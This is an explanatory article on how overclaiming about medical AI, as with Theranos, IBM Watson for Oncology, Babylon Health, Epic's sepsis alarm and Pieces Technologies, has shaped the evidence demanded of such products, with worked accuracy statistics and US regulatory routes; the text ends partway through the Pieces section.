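# How overclaiming scandals changed the evidence demanded of medical AI

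## How a claim about a medical AI product is tested

Medical AI is software that learns patterns from patients' data and uses them in care. It may read a scan, score a patient's risk or answer a question about symptoms. Several companies' claims about the accuracy and benefits of medical AI and other health technology have been publicly discredited. Theranos falsely claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm inside the records software of hundreds of US hospitals, missed most cases of sepsis when outside researchers checked it. People disagree about whether such failures lead regulators, hospitals and investors to ask for better evidence, and understanding that disagreement requires knowing what better evidence would be.

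### Overclaiming and fraud

A maker overclaims when it states that a product does more than the evidence shows, whether or not the maker knows it. Fraud is overclaiming with intent to deceive, and the word fits only where a court has found that intent or the maker has admitted it. Anyone can spot overclaiming by comparing the claim with the evidence, but proving fraud requires showing what the maker knew at the time, which usually takes internal documents and witnesses.

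*AI in Medicine Is Overhyped*, a Scientific American article by Visar Berisha and Julie Liss of Arizona State University, describes how easily honest researchers can overclaim. Developers train a model on part of their data and hold the rest back to test it. If they look at the held-back data, even by accident, and adjust the model until it does well there, the test no longer shows how well the model works on new data. Researchers call this data leakage. Journals also prefer high accuracy figures, and weaker models go unpublished. Both effects are largest for small datasets, which would explain why reported accuracy falls as datasets get bigger, even though more data should improve it.

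### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, matters most to a nurse answering alarms.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, give figures that show how the three relate. They ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system around Boston. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 1,049 of them, or 3.3%. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the researchers treated a score of 25 or more as an alarm. Their percentages work out to roughly these counts:

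| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 650 | 3,830 |
| No alarm | 399 | 27,070 |

Sensitivity is 650 out of 1,049, or 62%. Specificity is 87.6%, which sounds respectable. But patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by about 29 to 1, so the 12.4% of them who set off the alarm swamp the true cases. Of some 4,480 alarms, 650 were right, a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every true one. The general formula is:

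positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. If one patient in five had sepsis, the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a positive predictive value of 56%.

The figure that makers and papers quote most is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is a probability:

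AUROC = the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect model scores 1.0. The AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a ward has to choose a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of the Epic model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland. When the threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 20% of the alarms were correct in Cleveland and 26% in Portland, where sepsis was more than three times as common among patients.

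An AUROC also depends on what the researchers count. Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once. When they counted the model's hourly predictions and checked whether sepsis followed each one within eight hours, they got 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-stay method makes the model look better because, for a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window that nobody on the ward can identify in advance. Patients without sepsis also mostly went home within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The gap is probably not always so wide. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour horizon at their four sites, but those sites had tuned the model to their own past patients, and Tufts had not.

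### The ladder of evidence

Four kinds of test can support a claim about a medical AI product: accuracy tests on the developer's own data, external validation, prospective use in a clinic, and trials that measure patient outcomes. Each supports a stronger claim than the one before it.

A model's accuracy on its developer's own data shows that there is a pattern to find, but not whether the pattern comes from the disease or from the hospital that supplied the records. *Beyond pCR Prediction* (2026), a review of AI for tailoring breast cancer treatment, grades studies by how rigorously they test their models. Studies that test a model on a random subset held out from the same dataset get the lowest grade, however high the AUROC. The grading scale is the reviewers' own, not an official standard, but it separates a model's score from the difficulty of the test, which product announcements tend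 to merge.

External validation means testing the finished model on patients from places or times that the developer did not use to build it. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) describes how James Zou and colleagues at Stanford trained a model to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from Stanford patients, then tested it on patients from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland and a Boston hospital. The model was almost 10% less accurate at both, and in Boston it did better for white patients than for Black patients. A good result in external validation supports a claim about accuracy but provides little evidence about how the model performs in use, because these tests mostly run on old records, with no clinician reading the output and deciding what to do about it.

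Prospective use closes part of that gap. The developer freezes the model and runs it on patients as they arrive, when some of their data may be missing or late. Hospitals often begin in silent mode, where staff do not see the software's scores, which allows a clean measure of accuracy because the scores cannot affect care. Once the alarms go live, a hospital also learns how many there are and whether anyone acts on them. It may find automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discusses in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Staff may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alarm went off. Live use also makes accuracy harder to measure. If an alarm leads a doctor to treat an infection early and sepsis never develops, the alarm is counted as false.

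Hospitals often silence repeat alarms for some hours to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual predictions fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis tend to set off an early alarm that counts as false, and the mute then hides the later one that would have been useful. The simulation covered one health system and used an untuned model, so it does not show that muting fails everywhere, but it does show that the same software can perform quite differently at two hospitals depending on how they mute its alarms.

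None of this shows that patients do better. Outcome evidence, meaning evidence on whether a product changes things such as deaths or readmissions, comes most reliably from a randomised trial, where patients are assigned by chance to care with or without the product. An accurate product can still fail such a trial. PROTEUS, a randomised trial at twenty UK centres, tested AI that helps doctors read stress echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart under exertion) and decide whom to refer for an invasive examination of the arteries. The trial aimed to show that the AI was no worse than usual practice by more than a margin fixed in advance, but it did not show this. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* (2026) draws the lesson that results depend on the clinical pathway, including workflow and how people respond to a machine. The PROTEUS investigators thought that less experienced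 centres might still benefit, but that would need its own trial.

A randomised trial does not always measure patient outcomes. PROTEUS, for example, measured referral decisions. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a scoping review, cites earlier reviews which found that many machine learning trials were too small and relied on stand-in measures. Randomised trials are also rare. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026) cites a count of 4,667 medical AI studies, of which 88.2% were preclinical and 2.4% were randomised trials. A trial is evidence only for the version of the software it tested. Many published trials do not report which version of the algorithm they used, so a buyer may be unable to tell whether the result applies to the software on offer.

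Brady's *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI* summarises a 2026 editorial in *Nature Medicine*, which argues that evidence should match the strength of the claim and that medical AI should meet the same standard as drug development. A maker that promises smoother workflow would need a study of workflow. *PRIME 2.0* (2025), a checklist for AI in heart imaging, instead bases the evidence required on risk. It calls for trials where a mistake could do serious harm and accepts data from routine care as an alternative where the risk is lower. For a low-risk tool with an ambitious claim, the editorial's rule would therefore require stronger evidence than the checklist's. The editorial also objects that makers announce clinical benefits even though there is no agreed threshold for evidence.

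### Why a good figure falls on new patients

A model most often performs differently at a new hospital because the patients are different. At Tufts, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.87 and a specificity of 99.2% for patients under 34, but 0.75 and 67.8% for those over 69. A hospital with many elderly patients would therefore get many more false alarms from the same software. The score threshold needed to catch a given share of cases also varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could overwhelm its staff with alarms or miss most of its cases.

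Sometimes the definition of the disease has changed. Sepsis has no single decisive test, so researchers identify it by criteria, which have been revised several times. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* (2022) reports a Dutch model whose simplified form scored 0.80, on a measure equivalent to the AUROC, at a hospital that used an older definition, and 0.70 at a second hospital that used a newer one. The patients also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the definition alone. A developer can also choose a label that is not clinical, such as a billing code. This records what a hospital charged for, which is related to what the patient had but is not the same.

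The subtlest cause is an input that reflects what the doctor already suspects. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they think a patient has an infection, so a model that uses those orders has partly learned to detect the doctor's suspicion. Such a model appears to predict infections early when tested on past records, but on the ward its alarm comes after the doctor has acted. Antibiotic orders also mean something different at a hospital with other prescribing habits.

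Wong and colleagues name the antibiotic inputs, the non-clinical labels and limited generalisability as possible reasons for version 1's poor performance, but don't work out how much each contributed. To check version 2 for the same weakness, they moved the cutoff for its predictions back from the onset of sepsis to the first sign that a clinician suspected it, which was an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 across the four sites to 0.80–0.90. Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65–0.84 with the cutoff at onset. So a maker can repair this fault in a way that people outside the company can verify.

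### The US routes to market

A maker that wants to sell a medical device in the United States usually takes one of three routes. For 510(k) clearance, it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the "predicate". The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* requires the two devices to have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The supporting data may come from patients or from bench tests and software checks. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that have no predicate and pose low to moderate risk. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

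Nearly all medical AI goes through the 510(k) route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 FDA authorisations up to June 2026: 1,553 by 510(k), 40 by De Novo and 21 by premarket approval. A De Novo device can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions, and 22 of the 40 De Novo grants opened categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices. Speed is part of the 510(k) route's appeal. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) gives median review times, for AI devices up to 2024, of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for premarket approval.

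FDA clearance does not indicate a particular level of evidence. A cleared product may have been tested in a trial or only on old scans. Outsiders often cannot tell which because, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the public summaries leave out most of what makers may submit. In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark, by which the maker declares that it meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must first examine the maker's evidence.

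### What escapes review

Some products reach US patients without following any of these routes. *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA has mostly chosen not to review such tests, and a federal court struck down its 2024 attempt to start reviewing them (Federal Register, 2025). Theranos offered its blood tests largely as laboratory-developed tests.

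Congress exempted much decision support software, which advises clinicians, from device review. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must give recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely on it. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because nobody has time to check its reasoning. Alarms for sepsis or stroke are devices for the same reason. In non-binding guidance, the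 FDA asks makers of exempt software to describe how they validated it, but the agency does not check that description before sale.

General chatbots are the least settled case. The FDA reads the definition of a device as covering software that gives medical recommendations to patients. But whether a product is a device depends on its intended use, which the maker's statements do much to determine. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 with a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosing or treating any condition (quoted in Team Consulting's *Regulation by design*, 2026). Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that people plainly do use it for diagnosis from symptoms and that the FDA is obliged to intervene.

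A narrower product can take the ordinary route. UpDoc, whose language model talks to patients on behalf of their clinicians, received a 510(k) letter in December 2025. The company describes it as the first cleared software device of its kind, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on the wider class of devices built on generative AI and took comments until October 19, 2026, on what a regulatory framework should contain.

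## Five health technology claims that failed

Five products come up repeatedly in arguments about evidence for medical AI: the Theranos blood tests, IBM's Watson for Oncology, Babylon Health's symptom checker, Epic's sepsis alarm and Pieces Technologies' note-writing software. Courts found fraud at Theranos. No court has found that the other four makers intended to deceive, and none of them has admitted to it. Epic and Pieces deny that their figures were wrong.

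### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at age 19, to replace blood draws from the arm with finger pricks. By 2013, when it began testing customers in Walgreens pharmacies, the company claimed that its own technology could run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood. Although the product contained no AI, it comes up in debates about medical AI because the claim was easy to check and for years nobody outside the company checked it. Theranos published no account of how its technology worked and did not ask independent laboratories to evaluate it, yet investors at one point valued the company at $9 billion.

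A finger-prick yields very little blood, and squeezing the finger can burst red blood cells and mix in fluid from the surrounding tissue, which distorts some results, particularly potassium. Theranos's own analyser, the Edison, could run only a narrow class of test. According to the complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed in 2018, Theranos used the Edison for about 12 of the more than 200 tests on its menu, ran another 50 to 60 on commercial machines altered to accept small samples, and ran the rest on ordinary analysers or sent them to other laboratories. The commercial machines needed more liquid than a finger-prick provides, so staff diluted the samples, which can lower a substance's concentration below the level that a machine measures reliably. John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal revealed the use of conventional machines in October 2015.

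Three months earlier the FDA had given Theranos the only clearance it ever received, for a finger-prick test for antibodies to herpes simplex virus type 1. The company presented the clearance as an endorsement of its technology, but it was no evidence about the company's tests for cholesterol, potassium or blood clotting, which the FDA had not reviewed.

Two outside checks covered a wider range of Theranos's tests. In one, in July 2015, a team led by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York had Theranos and two large conventional laboratory companies make the same 22 measurements on 60 healthy adults. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two. The study was small and could not show which company was right about any one participant, but the companies' cholesterol results differed enough to affect a doctor's decision.

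The other check was an inspection by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs public health insurance and oversees laboratories that test patients' samples. Its inspectors visited the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, in autumn 2015. In January 2016 the agency told the company that failings in its blood-clotting work put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Doctors use clotting results to set the dose of blood thinners, and a wrong dose can cause a haemorrhage or a stroke. Theranos then voided two years of Edison results. In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Theranos closed its laboratories that autumn and dissolved in 2018. The inspection system worked, but only after the company had been selling tests for about two years.

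In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes on four counts concerning investors, one of conspiracy and three of wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). It acquitted her on all four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three other investor counts. Some of the trial evidence concerned faked validation, and Holmes admitted putting the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough on reports that Theranos had written itself.

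Holmes's acquittals on the patient counts did not mean that the tests worked, because the jury had to decide whether she personally had set out to cheat patients of their money. Six months later a second jury convicted Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's former president, on all twelve counts, including those concerning patients. Both were convicted of defrauding investors, but only Balwani was convicted of defrauding patients.

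Holmes received 135 months, the lowest term in the sentencing guidelines' range, and entered prison on May 30, 2023. An appeals court upheld the outcome in February 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Federal court cuts Holmes sentence after finding no investor suffered hardship*. In January 2026, ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026) reported that she had requested clemency. Two months later, Judge Edward Davila cut the sentence to 123 months under a newer guideline for defendants who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". Holmes owes 12 investors $452 million in restitution, but Davila's reasoning, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026), was that hardship depends on each victim's finances, and the investors had declared when they bought shares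 that they could afford to lose everything. He added that the reduction "does not diminish the enormity" of the crimes.

As of September 2026, Holmes was in a minimum-security prison camp in Texas (The News International, *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes approved for halfway house move next year*, 2026). She is due to move to a halfway house near Austin on August 23, 2027 (WPXI, *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027*, 2026).

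### IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson to answer quiz questions, and in 2011 it beat two champions on the American television show Jeopardy! The company then reused the name and some of the technology in products for hospitals. It developed one of these, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The system used a cancer patient's details to sort possible treatments into three groups: recommended, worth considering and to be avoided. IBM sold it to hospitals in many countries as a way to share the expertise of a leading cancer centre.

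The software was trained on invented cases, which IBM called "synthetic". Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering wrote them and marked the treatment they would choose for each. A buyer might have assumed that the software had learned from large numbers of patients which treatments worked best. The health news site STAT reported in 2018 that the number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* notes that the recommended treatments came from a few specialists. Software trained this way can at best reproduce those specialists' preferences. It cannot learn that one treatment leads to longer survival than another, because it has no information about what happened to patients afterwards.

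The published tests had the same limitation. Most of them measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's recommended or acceptable treatments included the one that local doctors had chosen. In a study of 638 breast cancer patients at Manipal Hospitals in India, concordance was 73% with the doctors' original decisions and 93% after the hospital's panel of specialists reviewed the disputed cases. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about a third of cases and abandoned the project. Low concordance need not mean that Watson's advice was bad, since countries differ in the drugs they approve and pay for, and high concordance would not have shown that the advice was good. A tool that always agrees with the doctor adds nothing, and where they disagree, only outcome evidence can show which was right.

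In July 2018 STAT reported on internal slide presentations from the previous summer by the deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division. According to KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*, the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had identified. The slides largely attributed the errors to how IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors had trained Watson. In one example, reported in Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), Watson recommended that a patient with severe bleeding be given a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

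IBM replied that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation", and Morris (2018) noted in Fortune that no patients had come to harm. The bleeding case was probably a test of the system and not advice about a real patient, as Memorial Sloan Kettering maintained. IBM said by then that Watson had helped in the care of 84,000 patients, and nobody has shown that any of them received worse treatment because of it. The documents still matter because they show that senior staff knew of serious faults while the company was promoting the product. No prosecutor brought a case, so Watson for Oncology remains an example of overclaiming, not fraud.

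A separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had already failed. It began in 2012 and aimed to use the centre's own records to build a tool that would give advice on leukaemia and other cancers. Auditors from the University of Texas System, which owns MD Anderson, reported in late 2016 that the project had cost about $62 million and that doctors had not used the tool to treat patients. The centre had meanwhile switched to records software made by Epic, which the tool did not work with. The auditors examined contracts and spending, and said they were not judging whether the technology worked. Their report is therefore not evidence that Watson gave bad advice, though people often cite the $62 million as proof that it did.

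In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. IBM's announcement listed databases, a drug reference service and imaging software among the products included, but not Watson for Oncology.

### Babylon Health

Babylon, a London company that Ali Parsa founded in 2013, offered video consultations with doctors and an app that asked patients about their symptoms and suggested possible causes. In June 2018, at an event at the Royal College of Physicians, it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions from the exam that British doctors take to become general practitioners. The average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. News reports presented the result as a machine beating doctors.

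The comparison was weak in several ways. A pass mark is the lowest score that lets a candidate through, so it is a poor measure of how well the average doctor does. The Royal College of General Practitioners does not publish its past papers, so Babylon assembled its own set from sample questions and other public material. It chose only questions that test diagnosis, although the full examination covers much more. No doctor answered the same questions under the same conditions.

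Babylon released a second test at the same time, which its staff had carried out with a few outside doctors. Doctors acted out written cases as patients, and the AI and seven other doctors tried to diagnose them. The AI included the right condition in its list of possibilities in 80% of cases, while the individual doctors ranged from 64% to 94%. The research paper described the AI's diagnostic accuracy as comparable to the doctors', a more modest claim than the one made at the launch. It did claim that the AI's advice on how urgently to seek care was safer, because independent judges rated it safe slightly more often than the doctors' advice.

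Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong, three health informatics researchers, replied in The Lancet in November 2018 that the study offered no convincing evidence that the system would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse. Doctors entered the symptoms, and they know which details matter and what to call them, whereas a worried patient may leave out or misdescribe an important symptom. The study had only seven doctors, one of whom did much worse than the others and pulled their average down. It also reported no tests of whether the differences could be due to chance. The researchers recommended testing symptom checkers in stages, first with ordinary users in controlled conditions and later in real care, much as the ladder of evidence would require.

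David Watkins, a consultant oncologist in London, did some informal testing of that kind at no cost by typing invented symptoms into the public app. He posted the results online, at first under a pseudonym. In 2019 Watkins entered sudden chest pain and nausea for a 60-year-old smoker. The app suggested depression or a panic attack when the smoker was a woman, but raised the possibility of a heart attack when the smoker was a man. Hand-picked cases cannot give an error rate, and Babylon complained that Watkins had run thousands of tests to find a small number of failures. Even so, one such case is enough to disprove a claim that software is always safe.

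Babylon went public in New York in October 2021 at a valuation of about $4.2 billion. In August 2023 it shut its American business, and its British arm went into administration, a form of insolvency. eMed bought the British arm, including a practice with more than 100,000 National Health Service patients, for £500,000. Babylon collapsed because of its heavy losses, not because of the exam claim. It lost $221 million in 2022 alone, mostly on American contracts under which it took a fixed payment and bore the cost of patients' care. No court or regulator ever ruled on the 2018 claim, and the collapse did not resolve the questions that The Lancet's correspondents had raised about the evidence for it.

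### Epic's sepsis alarm

Epic Systems makes the software that stores the medical records of about half of American patients. In 2018 it released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, with an information sheet for customers that gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published the first large independent test in June 2021. They took 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, in which 2,552 patients, about 7%, developed sepsis. The hospital counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. The alarm went off in 6,971 stays, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. The other counts follow by subtraction:

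| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The Epic model's alarm caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 843 of the 6,971 patients it flagged had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Its specificity was 83% and its AUROC was 0.63. An alarm that flagged the same share of patients, 18%, at random would have caught 18% of the cases and been right 6.6% of the time, so the Epic model did slightly less than twice as well as chance.

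Even the 33% overstates how much the alarm helped, because doctors had already recognised many of the same patients. Of the 843 patients the alarm caught, 660 received antibiotics on time anyway. It might have changed something for the other 183, who made up 7% of all patients with sepsis, or one for every 38 alarms.

Epic cited the same number in its defence. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that in real use the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Both sides accepted that count but disagreed about whether it justified the other 6,788 alarms. The study cannot settle the disagreement because it did not measure how much an alarm burdens a busy ward or how many of the 183 patients would have done better with earlier treatment.

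The company objected mainly to the researchers' threshold, which it said was low and suited to a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible. It said ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUROC.

Epic also said that the study ignored the tuning hospitals must do before they use the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The design of the first version weakens this objection. It was a regression formula with fixed weights, so a hospital could change who received alarms and at what score, but could not retrain the formula on its own patients. Epic had a stronger case when it rejected the charge of secrecy, because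 its customers could see the full formula and the accuracy figures, though patients and outside researchers could not.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and Michigan got such different figures from the same model because they had defined sepsis differently. He said Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment when a clinician intervened, so the label, like the antibiotic inputs, reflected what doctors already suspected. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

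A later study, University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how much the timing mattered. It covered 77,000 adult patients at the same health system, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, close to a coin toss, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The same model at the same hospital could beat Epic's published range or be almost useless, depending on which hours were counted. A warning system needs to be accurate in the early hours. Epic's claim was accurate for the question it had tested, but Epic overclaimed by offering that result as evidence of early warning.

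Results varied at other hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues report that the AUROC in published tests of version 1 ranged from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals in one network found that the model did worse where patients were sicker, with more sepsis and cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Another study, of patients from 2019 and 2020, compared the model with older checklists that nurses can score by hand. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the model was more accurate than the checklists at its highest scores, but missed more cases and raised the alarm later. Epic replied that hospitals mostly used lower thresholds, which give earlier alarms.

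The problem extends to Epic's other prediction tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five of them, including tools that predict readmission and missed appointments, and found lower and more variable AUROCs than Epic had reported.

One randomised trial, published in 2022, had results that favoured the sepsis alarm. Emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland received either usual care or care in which doctors and pharmacists also saw the alarm. Patients in the alarm group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, against 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial had about 600 patients at one hospital, and the pharmacists may have done as much good as the software. But unlike the larger studies of accuracy,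 it measured patient outcomes, and it suggests that a mediocre alarm can still help if the right people respond to it.

#### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021 and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. By Epic's dates, the work started four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the publicity cannot have prompted it, although it may have influenced what Epic changed. Version 2 uses a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that it said did not exist when it built the first model.

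Three groups have since tested version 2 on hospital-wide populations. Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues ran the studies that supplied the examples of accuracy figures earlier. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They then ran it silently on 198,494 new ones between March and August 2024. All the figures in the table count each hospital visit once and use Sepsis-3:

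| Hospital system | Tested by | Trained on local patients | AUROC | Share of cases caught | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.85 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.90 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.92 | 60% | 20% |
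| Mass General Brigham | Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine | Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Epic told Wong and colleagues in a February 2025 video meeting that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests at three sites. Five of the six results above fall within or above that range, and Michigan's is just below it, so this time the company's claim held up in outside tests. The new version also performed better than the old one at every threshold at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites. With both set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new model's alarms were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's.

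Researchers tested both versions of the model at the University of Michigan. In the 2021 study, version 1 caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Version 2 caught 60% of cases, and 13% of its alarms were correct. Specificity was 83% for both. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one included emergency patients who went home, but it suggests that version 2 finds many more cases without its alarms being more reliable.

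The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, and the researchers excluded them. That leaves 70 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and the alarm caught 42 of them, fewer than the 60 a hospital might expect. An early warning might not have helped much with people who were already septic on arrival, however.

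Dutta and colleagues' results give another reason for caution about the high AUROCs. Two thirds of the visits in their study were to emergency departments and ended with the patient going home. Few of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily give them low scores, which raised the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, against 0.89 overall. The model's scores performed best in the emergency department, worse on wards and worst in intensive care, so it is weakest among the patients whose sepsis is hardest for staff to spot.

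They also tested again whether the model's scores reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under Sepsis-3, but counting only those from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop when they used lactate orders as the cutoff, though the two groups set up their comparisons differently. Version 2 largely avoids the fault that made version 1 fail, but part of it may remain at some hospitals.

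None of the three groups tested whether version 2 reduces deaths. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Pieces Technologies

Pieces, a company in Dallas, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' care and draft notes in their records. The danger is that the model may hallucinate, stating something false as if it were in the record, such as an allergy the patient does not have. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

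A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. Suppose that the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 summaries and a reviewer checks *n* of them. The chance of finding no severe hallucination at all is:

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a reviewer must check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in that many would be about 5%. This calculation has a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on a rate at about 3/*n* when no events occur in *n* trials. If a doctor took five minutes to check each summary against the patient's record, the review would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. A single severe error would raise the number of summaries needed to about 470,000.

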